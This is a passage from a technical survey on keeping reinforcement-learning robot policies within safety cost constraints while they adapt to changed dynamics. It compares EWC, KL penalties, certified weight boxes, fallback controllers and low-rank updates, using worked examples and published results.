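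CPO also kept cost in its objective throughout, so the experiment does not test reward-only fine-tuning. If CPO did forget the constraint, the likely causes are interference from the other tasks or an outdated cost estimate. The experiment with running robots is closer to the problem of changed dynamics, because the robots' bodies changed while their goal and speed limit stayed the same.

### Choosing the penalty strength

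In 2025, Coursey and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah robot first intact and then without its back leg, trying penalty strengths $\lambda$ of 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 25 and 100. Every value reduced forgetting compared with plain PPO, but larger values did not consistently reduce it more than smaller ones. They chose 10 because it kept performance on the intact robot most stable and still let the damaged robot learn.

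Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same with a simulated car that learned to park in spaces at four different angles, one after another. By the end of training, the success rate on earlier angles had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points with plain PPO, and by 81 or 82 points with $\lambda$ at 0.5, 1 or 10. The strongest penalty also halved the head start that earlier training gave the car on the next angle.

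Soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience, kept its first parking skill until newer data began to replace the old data in its memory. Engineers who can store old experience and use such an algorithm may get better results than with EWC.

The two-weight example shows one way that raising $\lambda$ can fail.

| $\lambda$ | Change in the everyday weight | Change in the ledge weight | Share of the useful change made |
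|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.97 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.83 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.33 | 34% |

Making the penalty ten times stronger reduces the movement of the ledge weight by only about 15%. A penalty strong enough to hold that weight in place also prevents most of the adaptation. Changing $\lambda$ can't correct a wrong importance estimate, because $\lambda$ multiplies every importance by the same number.

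Published values of $\lambda$ are a poor guide. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for Atari games, while *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tried values from 12 to 175 and found 25 best. In their 2026 experiments, Coursey and colleagues used 12.9 for HalfCheetah, 11.2 for Ant and 23.1 for the mug tasks. They chose these values for PPO with EWC based on reward alone and reused them for Safe EWC, so they never tuned $\lambda$ to preserve a constraint.

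The best $\lambda$ also depends on how the software calculates Fisher information. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared several common methods on image classification. Some popular libraries save time by squaring a batch's combined gradient instead of each example's gradient, so positive and negative gradients cancel before the squaring. On an easy benchmark, this shortcut didn't change the best accuracy, but the best $\lambda$ was orders of magnitude larger.

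On a harder benchmark, accuracy was 84.9% with an exact calculation, 83.4% with the batch shortcut and 69.5% without EWC. An exact calculation on only 500 examples reached 84.6%, so van de Ven recommends using fewer examples before resorting to an approximation. The exact calculation is also possible for a policy with a few discrete actions, by weighting each action's squared gradient by its probability. For a Gaussian policy, halving the exploration noise $\sigma$ quadruples the Fisher information of the weights that set the mean action, which has the same effect on them as quadrupling $\lambda$.

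An engineer therefore has to search for $\lambda$ on her own system, preferably in a simulator with a change in dynamics like the one she expects. She can start with zero and a small positive value, then increase $\lambda$ by factors of about three until the policy barely changes. If the policy still changes freely at very large values, the penalty may not be reaching the gradient. At each value, she should measure reward and cost under both the old and the new dynamics, over several seeds, and include episodes that start near hazards. The best choice is the smallest $\lambda$ at which the retention loss is acceptable and the adapted policy meets its budget under the new dynamics. If every value either allows too much retention loss or prevents reward from recovering, it is better to re-estimate the importances with more data from near the hazards than to search more finely for $\lambda$.

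## Penalizing departures from the earlier policy's actions

EWC protects the wrong weights when its importance estimates are wrong. A KL penalty needs no such estimates, because it compares the two policies' actions directly. For each state in a batch, the software runs the policy in training and a frozen copy of the prior policy, and lowers the objective according to how far their action probabilities differ:

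$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the prior policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike PPO's clip, the penalty always measures distance from $\pi_0$.

A weight penalty such as EWC discourages moving a weight even if the policy's behavior stays the same. A KL penalty lets the weights move freely as long as the actions don't change, and it measures large changes as accurately as small ones. If a policy that took a dangerous shortcut 5% of the time now takes it half the time, the divergence in that state is 0.83. If the earlier policy took the shortcut only 0.1% of the time, a rise to half the time gives a divergence of 2.8. The KL penalty therefore gives more protection to behavior the earlier policy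 avoided more strongly, whereas EWC gives it less.

This depends on the order of the two policies in the formula. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that the order used here heavily penalizes a new model for putting probability where the reference model put little. If the policies were swapped, the two divergences would be 0.49 and 0.69, so near-perfect avoidance would get little extra protection.

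For a robot arm with continuous actions, the policy usually outputs a mean action and adds Gaussian noise. If both policies have the same noise $\sigma$, the divergence for one joint is $(\mu - \mu_0)^2 / (2\sigma^2)$, where $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean actions. If fine-tuning raises a joint's mean speed near its limit from 5 to 10 degrees per second, the divergence is 0.5 when $\sigma$ is 5 and 12.5 when $\sigma$ is 1. A value of $\beta$ that works for a noisy policy may therefore prevent a less noisy one from changing much.

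### Which states the penalty protects

The formula averages over states that the engineer must choose, usually from the data collected during adaptation. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) computes its penalty on states that the robot meets during fine-tuning. This discourages changes to the policy's actions in states it now visits, but does not directly protect its behavior at a ledge it no longer approaches.

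The penalty also gives little protection in rarely visited states. Suppose one visited state in 1,000 is at the ledge, where the probability of stepping off rises from 0.1% to 50%. The divergence in that state is 2.8, but it adds only 0.003 to the average. This matters more when the change comes from learning in other states than when it comes from reward at the ledge itself. Rare visits reduce the reward gained at the ledge by the same factor as the penalty, but they don't reduce the updates from frequently visited states. Those updates change the shared weights, and the penalty at the ledge is too small to do much to counteract them.

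Storing states from the old dynamics, with extra ones from near hazards, and computing part of the penalty on them protects old behavior better. If ledge states make up a tenth of the penalty's batch, the same change adds 0.28 to the average. The engineer needs only the stored states and the frozen policy, not cost labels or access to the old dynamics. Wołczyk and colleagues preserved a simulated arm's skill at the later tasks in its sequence by using stored states this way.

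Penalizing departures from the earlier policy's actions on stored states can reduce retention loss, but it preserves old actions that may no longer be safe under the new dynamics. The penalty can therefore make the constraint harder to meet. One compromise is to apply it mainly in states where the old action is still right, but identifying those states requires some knowledge of what has changed.

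### How far the policy moves

For a single state, the effect of the penalty has an exact formula. Let $A(a)$ be the advantage of each action, held fixed. The policy should maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)A(a) - \beta\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} = -\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\,e^{A(a)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{A(a)/\beta}$, gives one, which we can call $\pi^*$. The objective then becomes

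$$-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta\ln Z.$$

The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{A(a)/\beta}.$$

Lambert gives the same derivation for language models, with a reward for each response in place of the advantage.

With two actions, the penalized optimum multiplies the prior odds of an action by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is its advantage over the other. In the earlier two-action example, the prior policy takes the shortcut 5% of the time, or odds of 0.053. The shortcut's advantage is 2 on reward alone and −1 when the cost term is restored. The last column of the table adds a harmless choice, where the prior policy picks two actions equally often and one of them now earns 2 more.

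| $\beta$ | Shortcut, reward only | Shortcut, reward with cost | Better harmless action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0% | 4.5% | 55% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 73% |
| 1 | 28% | 1.9% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 0.7% | 98% |

When the policy is fine-tuned on reward alone, the shortcut becomes more likely at every value of $\beta$. A penalty strong enough to keep it near 5% also prevents nearly all of the useful change, because the formula treats dangerous and harmless improvements alike. With the cost term restored, a weaker penalty improves both columns. The KL penalty limits how much avoidance the policy loses, but it doesn't replace the cost term.

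The penalty works better if the prior policy took the shortcut less often. If that policy took it 0.1% of the time, reward-only training would raise the rate to 0.7% with $\beta = 1$ and to 5% with $\beta = 0.5$. Extra constrained training before adaptation can therefore make the penalty more effective, as long as the shortcut's reward advantage stays moderate.

In a real task, the advantages change with what the policy does later, and the software has to estimate them. An error in an estimate changes the odds exponentially. If a critic overestimates the shortcut's advantage by 1, the odds of taking the shortcut at $\beta = 0.5$ are 7.4 times too high.

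### A bound on the adapted policy's cost

An engineer might hope that a policy close to a safe one must also be safe. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, makes it possible to check how close is close enough. Applied to constraint cost, as in *CSPO* (2026), it reads

$$J_C(\pi) - J_C(\pi_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_0}(s,a)\big].$$

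Here $d^{\pi}$ is the share of time the adapted policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. $A_C^{\pi_0}(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following the prior policy, rather than following the prior policy throughout. Both policies must run under the same dynamics, here the new ones.

In any state, the adapted policy has moved some probability from one set of actions to another. The amount moved is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the cost of a step lies between 0 and $c_{\max}$, future cost lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving probability can therefore raise expected future cost by at most the amount moved times $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\text{TV}$ be the largest total variation distance in any state. Then

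$$J_C(\pi) \;\le\; J_C(\pi_0) + \frac{\text{TV}\cdot c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \text{TV} \le \sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}}{2}}.$$

The second inequality, Pinsker's, converts a bound on the divergence in every state into a bound on $\text{TV}$. The factor $1-\gamma$ appears twice because the policy can depart from its earlier behavior at every step and each departure can affect every later step.

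Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $c_{\max} = 1$, the budget is 2, and the prior policy has a cost of 2.5 under the new dynamics. If the divergence is at most 0.0002 in every state, $\text{TV}$ is at most 0.01 and the adapted policy's cost is at most 3.5. At a divergence of 0.02, the bound is 12.5, which is vacuous because no policy can have a cost above 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even a divergence of 0.0002 gives a vacuous bound.

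A divergence of 0.0002 is also tiny in practice, since it allows the shortcut's probability to rise from 5% to only 5.4%. Keeping the divergence that small in the two-action example would take a $\beta$ of about 22. At $\beta = 1$, the divergence is 0.28, more than a thousand times as large. The bound is therefore little help at penalty strengths that permit useful adaptation.

Its first term, the prior policy's cost under the new dynamics, is the more serious problem because it includes the transfer gap. If the prior policy already breaks the limit, staying close to it does not guarantee that the adapted policy will meet the limit. The same argument shows that the adapted policy's cost is at least 2.5 minus the allowed change. If the divergence is below 0.00005 in every state, that change is less than 0.5 and the adapted policy is certain to exceed the limit.

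Limiting the departure in every state is impractical, so methods often limit its average instead. *OSIL* (2026), which learns safe policies from recorded trajectories, does this to keep its optimization tractable. The cost bound above still holds if the average is over the right states. In the lemma, these are the states that the adapted policy visits under the new dynamics, and fresh adaptation data contain roughly those states. Bounding the cost under the old dynamics would require averaging over the states that the adapted policy would visit under those dynamics, which the adaptation data don't include.

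### When the prior policy already breaks the limit

An older method, Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration (SPACE), takes an unsafe starting point into account. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, designed it to learn from a baseline policy that may be poor at the task, unsafe or both. Each update has three steps:

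1. Take a small step that raises reward.
2. Move the result to the nearest policy within an allowed distance $h_D$ of the baseline, where distance is the discounted total divergence over an episode.
3. Move that result to the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within the budget.

The cost step comes last, so satisfying the constraint takes priority over staying close to the baseline policy. The second step still lets the baseline guide learning, which is useful when the baseline is unsafe but has most of the right skills.

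The allowed distance starts small. It grows when cost has risen since the last update, since there may be no safe policy within the present distance, or when reward has fallen, since the learner may need more freedom. In the experiments the new distance was

$$h_D + v\,(J_C - d)^2,$$

where $d$ is the budget and $v$ a constant. With a budget of 2, a cost of 2.5 and $v = 1$, the distance grows by 0.25. If reward falls while cost is exactly on budget, the formula adds nothing, so it doesn't provide the extra freedom in that case.

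The team tested SPACE on five simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. Two tasks involved robots, two involved traffic control and one was a car-racing game with a limit on braking. In the robot tasks, one baseline had almost no cost but performed poorly, and another exceeded the cost limit. SPACE met the limit with either baseline. The unsafe baseline, which earned more reward, helped more early in training, and the safe one helped more later.

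In the racing game, the baseline came from human driving and earned very little reward. SPACE moved closer to the baseline at first and away from it later. Of the methods compared in the three traffic and racing tasks, only SPACE met the constraint every time. It earned at least 10% more reward than the best alternative in two tasks, but less in the third, where the alternatives broke the limit. SPACE also benefited from adjusting the distance, earning 2.3 times as much reward as a fixed-distance version in a task where a robot had to move in a circle.

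The alternatives included a fixed penalty on divergence from the baseline and one meant to fade during training. The comparison with the fading penalty is hard to interpret because its published rule raises the weight to a power between 0 and 1 after each update, which moves the weight toward 1, not zero. Unless the code differed from the rule, the experiments didn't test a penalty that disappears.

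SPACE also needs a cost signal throughout training, and the learner didn't start from the baseline's weights. The dynamics stayed the same during training. These experiments are evidence that a learner can use an unsafe policy as a guide while it trains on cost, but they don't show that staying close to the baseline can replace the cost signal during reward-only fine-tuning.

### Relaxing the penalty over time

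Cho and colleagues ran the closest recent test of a KL penalty during fine-tuning. They trained policies on recorded data and then fine-tuned them by live interaction, without access to the old data. The tasks involved a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and a simulated robotic hand. Ordinary fine-tuning often caused success to collapse within the first 100,000 steps.

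Their method starts with a strong penalty and reduces it to zero in a straight line:

$$\beta_t = \beta_0\,\max\!\left(1 - \frac{t}{T_{\text{KL}}},\, 0\right).$$

Without a penalty, early success collapsed on all three tasks tested. A constant penalty could prevent the collapse, but it limited final success when the pretrained policy was mediocre. The declining penalty most consistently combined early stability with final success. It helped most when the pretrained policy was already good, which makes sense because a poor policy has little to preserve.

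The team tried penalizing changes in the reward critic instead. This slowed the critic's drift, but the collapse persisted. Their theory gives one reason to keep the policy close to the pretrained one. If the critic is accurate in the states the pretrained policy visits, it should remain fairly accurate for a policy that stays nearby. The same reasoning should apply to a cost critic, unless changed dynamics have already made it inaccurate.

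Cho and colleagues measured task success, not constraint cost. The difference matters for a declining penalty because, once the penalty reaches zero, reward still protects a useful skill but not cost avoidance. In the two-action example, reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 raises the shortcut's probability from 28% to 74% and then to 99%. When fine-tuning uses reward alone, a declining penalty just postpones the loss of cost avoidance, so it is suitable only if the objective includes cost by the time the penalty ends.

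No published work appears to test directly whether a KL penalty can replace the cost signal. A control run could test this by training on reward alone, with a KL penalty toward the prior policy, at several values of $\beta$. Josifovski and colleagues ran the reward-only control only with EWC as the penalty.

### How well divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that divergence from the prior policy predicts forgetting, even when it is measured only on the new task. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. At the same performance on a new task, reinforcement learning forgot less and stayed closer to the original model. If divergence does predict forgetting, an engineer could monitor it during adaptation without returning to the old conditions.

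Their best-known figure is an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning that a curve based on divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Lambert quotes the figure without mentioning that it comes from a small image classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained that network to recognize clothing and to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. With about 500 runs per method, including partly trained networks, divergence was a much better predictor than any measure of weight change:

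| Measure of change | $R^2$ for forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Weight change, scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The fourth measure resembles EWC's penalty, and its low score is some evidence for penalizing changes in actions instead of weights. The strongest evidence came from an experiment in which the team calculated which of all the correct ways to label the digits was closest to the original network's outputs, then trained on those labels. The resulting network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, so the training method does not fully explain how much a network forgets.

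In language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71. In the robot experiment, a simulated arm learned to pick up a can, and the team measured whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning again preserved more of the old skill, but the paper gives no $R^2$ for the robot.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship than Shenfeld and colleagues did. They trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic, and measured the average drop on other tasks. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and this drop was 0.52, so a linear fit explains 27% of the variation. Each estimate of divergence used only 100 examples, so noise may account for part of the difference between the two results.

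Some exceptions are large. One small model had a divergence of 35 after reinforcement learning on arithmetic and lost 0.9 percentage points on other tasks. After supervised training on general knowledge with its own correct answers, its divergence was 3, but it lost 14 points. With a larger model's answers instead, its divergence was 9 and it lost 12 points. Divergence over a whole answer grows with the answer's length, which may explain why the numbers differ so much between tasks. Length explains the last comparison less easily, because both runs used the same task.

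Chen, Razin and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. The balance between new learning and forgetting barely changed, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They attribute the low forgetting mainly to training on the model's own current outputs, known as on-policy data. Supervised training came close to the same result when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

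Neither paper supports the conclusion that reinforcement learning is safe for a constrained policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified case where answers are either right or wrong, that policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy closest to the original. If success requires the shortcut, that policy takes it. In simulations by Chen, Razin and colleagues, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new target was far from the starting policy. In experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues, agents lost skills during reinforcement learning with no supervised training involved.

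Both papers measured accuracy or task success, not cost against a budget. The two safety datasets in Chen, Razin and colleagues' average come closest, but an average can hide a loss on one dataset. For a robot, measuring divergence on new data can also miss the loss, which may be confined to hazardous states that no longer appear in that data. An engineer can monitor divergence on stored hazardous states as well. A rise is a good reason to stop and measure cost, but cost still needs to be measured when divergence is low, because the earlier policy's actions may be unsafe under the new dynamics.

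## Hard limits on updates and fallback controllers

EWC and the KL penalty both penalize departures from the prior policy, but a large enough reward outweighs a penalty of any fixed strength. Suppose reward rises by $g$ for every unit that a weight moves, and the weight's importance is 0.2. With an EWC strength of 10, training maximizes $g\delta - \frac{10}{2}(0.2)\,\delta^2$, so the weight moves by $\delta = g/2$. If $g$ is ten times larger, the weight moves ten times as far. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, a shortcut that the prior policy took 5% of the time becomes more likely than not once its advantage exceeds $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. Doubling $\beta$ doubles this threshold, but no finite $\beta$ removes it, and an engineer has to choose $\beta$ before she knows how much the new dynamics will reward unsafe behavior.

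Anisimov and colleagues raise this objection to EWC. Their alternative, SafeAdapt, keeps the weights in a region where every policy acts safely under the old conditions, even if policies outside it would earn more reward. Another approach lets the policy change and adds a fallback controller that takes over when the machine is in danger.

### Certifying a box of weights

SafeAdapt starts with a list of safety-critical states, where some action could lead directly to an unsafe state, and the safe actions in each. To build the list, the engineer needs a rule for unsafe actions, such as moving toward an adjacent hole on a frozen lake, but does not need to know the rest of the dynamics.

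The software then looks for the largest box around the prior policy's weights $\theta^*$ in which the safe actions keep enough probability in every listed state $s$:

$$\max_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \sum_i \log \alpha_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{|\theta_i - \theta^*_i| \le \alpha_i}\; \min_{s}\; \sum_{a\ \text{safe in}\ s} \pi_\theta(a \mid s) > \text{threshold}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is how far weight $i$ may move in either direction. The software can't try every policy in the box, so it uses interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network instead of a single number.

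Suppose a state has inputs 1 and 2, and the network gives each action a score. The safe action's weights are 1 and 0.5, so its score is $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$. The dangerous action's weights are both 0, so its score is 0. If each weight can move by up to 0.2, each score can change by up to $0.2 \times (1 + 2) = 0.6$. In the worst case, the safe action's score falls to 1.4 and the dangerous action's rises to 0.6, which gives the safe action a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) = 0.69$. The safe action keeps the higher score as long as every weight moves by less than 1/3.

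A box needn't have equal sides. Allowing almost 0.5 for the weights that multiply the input of 1, and almost 0.25 for those that multiply the input of 2, is just as safe in this state and gives a box with 27% more volume. In a deeper network, each layer's ranges feed into the next. The bounds loosen with depth because the calculation combines extreme values that could never occur together, so the certified box is smaller than it needs to be. Tighter methods take more computation.

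Finally, PPO trains the policy on the new task. After each gradient step, the software moves any weight outside the box back to the nearest edge. If a weight started at 0.80 and may move by at most 0.05, an update to 0.90 is reduced to 0.85. A stronger reward can't move the weight past that limit.

The box also avoids a weakness of EWC, whose importance estimates do little to protect behavior in rarely visited states. The certificate depends on the worst listed state, so a ledge the robot seldom reached counts as much as a place it visited constantly.

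### Why the threshold works

If a state has $k$ safe actions and the policy gives them more than $k/(k+1)$ of the probability in total, then the most likely action is safe. The safe actions have an average probability above $1/(k+1)$, so at least one of them exceeds $1/(k+1)$, while all the unsafe actions together have less than $1/(k+1)$.

The threshold is 0.5 with one safe action, 0.67 with two and 0.75 with three. Because it rises with the number of safe actions, $k$, SafeAdapt uses the threshold for the largest $k$ in any listed state for every listed state. In a grid world with four moves, this threshold is at most 0.75.

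Passing the threshold is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Anisimov and colleagues give the example of one safe action with a probability of 0.25 and four unsafe ones with 0.1875 each. The most likely action is safe, although the total safe probability is far below 0.5. Below the threshold, the policy can switch to an unsafe action even when the safe total rises. With two safe actions at 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one at 0.40, the policy picks a safe action. If the probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the policy picks the unsafe action.

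A prior policy can therefore behave safely everywhere and still fail the certificate, and SafeAdapt then stops without producing a box. Calculating the probabilities at a lower temperature, which means dividing all the scores by a number below 1, can avoid this. It raises the probability of the most likely action without changing which action that is. In the five-action example, a temperature of 0.2 raises the safe action's probability from 0.25 to 0.51, just over the threshold.

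### Results in two grid worlds

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The holes moved between the old task and the new one. The table gives averages over ten seeds. A trajectory is safe if the agent completes an episode without an unsafe action.

| Policy | Critical states safe, old task | Trajectories safe, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
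|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

All three methods solved the new task every time, so the box did not hinder adaptation on this small grid. The spread across seeds suggests that each policy was either always safe or never safe on the old task. If so, one of the ten plainly fine-tuned policies was safe, compared with six of the EWC policies. Plain fine-tuning made the policy unsafe in only 12% of the critical states, but most policies passed through at least one of those states on their route.

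In Poisoned Apple, a grid world where an agent collects good apples and avoids bad ones, plainly fine-tuned policies completed every old-task episode safely but were safe in only 93% of critical states. EWC gave the same results, while SafeAdapt kept both figures at 100%. SafeAdapt's reward on the old task still fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with plain fine-tuning, because the box protects safe actions but not the skill of finding apples.

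These experiments test forgetting more than they test whether reward leads the agent to violate constraints. Falling into a hole ends the episode with no reward, and a poisoned apple subtracts a point, so the reward already discourages both. A task that rewarded the agent for crossing a forbidden square would be a harder test of how much useful adaptation the box allows.

The team also tried larger lakes with the same network. SafeAdapt remained fully safe on the old task at every size, though its performance on the new task dropped modestly on the eight-by-eight grid. Plain fine-tuning left no safe trajectories on the old task.

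### Where the guarantee ends

Like the critical-state test, the method needs a finite list of states and known unsafe actions, and it looks only one step ahead. Even a coarse grid is impractical for a robot arm, because six joints with ten positions and ten speeds each give $10^{12}$ combinations. Every listed state must also have at least one safe action. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the rule for unsafe actions from a shield that looks further ahead, but have not tested this.

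The guarantee applies only if the policy always takes its most likely action. If three safe actions have a combined probability of just over 0.75, a policy that samples its actions could choose the unsafe one almost a quarter of the time. Over ten such states, it might avoid every unsafe action in only about 6% of episodes. PPO samples actions while it learns, so the guarantee doesn't cover exploration during adaptation either.

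When dynamics change, SafeAdapt's most important limitation is that it guarantees safety only under the old conditions. It bounds retention loss at zero for the listed hazards, but does not bound the transfer gap or the adapted policy's constraint cost on the new system. If ice makes a formerly safe step dangerous, the box may prevent the policy from changing that step. Adding the new hazards to the list helps only if the prior policy already handles them safely, because otherwise no box exists around that policy.

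The box may also contain no good policy for the new task. SafeAdapt uses a framework that Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) developed for classifiers and language models in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. They point out that a region containing only the original weights is perfectly safe but prevents all learning. Enlarging the region can never make the best available result worse, but the region may be large only in directions that don't help. They suggest using a little data from the new task to find useful directions before fixing the region.

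An engineer who wants to preserve behavior under several old conditions can keep the weights within the regions that all of those conditions allow. If one condition allows a weight between 0.75 and 0.85 and another allows it between 0.82 and 0.95, the weight must stay between 0.82 and 0.85. Each added condition may leave less room for adaptation, but never more.

### Testing each candidate before it runs

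*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) offers a guarantee for the new system instead. Its method, Dejavu, trains a candidate policy in simulation while a known safe policy keeps running on the real system. The candidate takes over only if data recorded from the current policy show, with high confidence, that the candidate's expected cost is within the budget.

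The test reweights the costs recorded under the current policy. If the current policy takes a shortcut 5% of the time and the candidate would take it 10% of the time, costs recorded after the shortcut count twice. Costs recorded after the longer route count $0.90/0.95 \approx 0.95$ times. The weights multiply over an episode, so ten such shortcuts would give a weight of 1,024. A few heavily weighted episodes then dominate the average, and the test needs far more data. Dejavu therefore works best with a KL penalty that keeps each candidate near the current policy.

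The software computes an upper limit on the candidate's average cost that stays valid however often someone checks it, so it can stop collecting data as soon as the limit falls within the budget. To cover an endless series of updates, it divides a fixed allowance for error. The first deployed policy gets half of the allowance for testing its successors, the next gets a sixth, then a twelfth, and so on. In the experiments, the chance that any deployed policy would ever exceed the budget was at most 10%, including the chance that the first one was unsafe.

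Tangri and Calliess compared methods on a running robot with a speed limit, a navigation task and an icy grid, with 20 seeds each and simulators that were deliberately too optimistic. Dejavu met its safety target in all three. CPO, trained directly on the real system, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the cost limit. The method of As and colleagues, which penalizes actions whose outcomes vary across randomized simulators, stayed safe without using real data, but it earned less than Dejavu and its penalty needed tuning for each system.

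Three requirements make Dejavu hard to use after a change in dynamics. First, the current policy must already be within the cost budget on the real system. The worked example fails this requirement because the prior policy's cost was 32 against a budget of 25. Second, the real dynamics must stay fixed while the test runs. Third, the recordings used for the test can't also train the candidate, so ordinary fine-tuning on hardware doesn't qualify. The running and navigation tasks were also allowed 10 million real steps, a thousand times what the KUKA arm used for each target.

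The guarantee also has a technical weakness. The software caps the weights to keep the calculation bounded. If the cap takes effect, the test underestimates cost and could pass an unsafe policy. Tangri and Calliess provide a measure of how much weight the cap removed, which an engineer should check before trusting a pass.

### Rank-1 updates and a recovery controller

A walking robot has no finite list of states, and it may fall on its first attempt with the prior policy. *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) combines two measures for this case, neither of which comes with a proof. It restricts how the weights can change and adds a second controller that takes over when the robot is about to fall.

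The restriction is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large language models cheaply. It freezes each layer's weights $W_0$ and trains two small matrices beside them:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row. For an input $x$, the layer's output changes by $B$ times the number $Ax$, so training can only set one direction of change and which inputs trigger it. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. Full fine-tuning would change all of them, while rank-1 adaptation trains 512 numbers. Since $B$ starts at zero, the first policy on the new system is exactly the prior policy.

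The recovery controller is a separate policy that returns the robot to a stable standing position. The team trained it in simulation with varied mass, friction and outside forces, and with a large penalty for failing. A filter monitors the robot's state and switches to the recovery controller if it predicts a problem such as too much tilt. People had to define the safe region by hand because the boundary learned in simulation didn't match the real robot's physics. Other safety critics trained only in simulation may have the same problem.

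The team moved a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot's policy from one simulator to another with different contact physics, then fine-tuned it to trot and to jump. They also tested jumping on the real robot. They deliberately used a fragile prior policy. The table shows average failures during training, such as falls, collisions and joint-limit violations, over four seeds.

| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
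| Full fine-tuning | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning with filter and recovery | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The jump figures are less certain than the trot figures. Daneshmand and colleagues give 17.5 failures for full fine-tuning with the filter in their table but 27 in their text. They also write that SLowRL had no failures on any seed, although the table gives an average of 2.0 failures for jumping.

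On either figure, the filter prevented many falls but far from all, and switching to rank-1 updates prevented most of the rest. SLowRL also recovered the original performance sooner, by 38% for trotting and 55% for jumping, so the robot had less time to fall. The shorter runs explain only part of the difference, because at a constant failure rate, a jump run 55% shorter would still have had about 8 failures, down from 17.5.

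Daneshmand and colleagues argue that the low rank itself acts as a safety filter by preventing the jerky commands that full fine-tuning can produce. During trot training, the change in action from one step to the next fell by 89% with SLowRL and 39% with full fine-tuning. But they don't report testing rank-1 adaptation without the recovery controller, so the low rank may work well only in combination with it. The two methods also used different learning rates, each tuned for speed.

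Rank 1 was enough for these tasks. It earned more reward than ranks 2, 4 and 8 after 75 minutes, and the higher ranks didn't overtake it within 230 minutes. On the real robot, an hour of training raised the jump's reward from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning with the filter leveled off near −15. All tests were on flat ground, and the team expects that stairs or debris may need a higher rank.

However, adapting only the policy with the reward critic frozen never produced a good gait, because the critic's value estimates still reflected the first simulator's physics. The critic needed its own rank-1 update. A cost critic would probably need one too, but SLowRL has no cost budget and its prior policy had not learned to satisfy one, so the failure counts are evidence about safe training, not about whether a learned constraint survives fine-tuning.

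### Why few weights can still change a policy a lot

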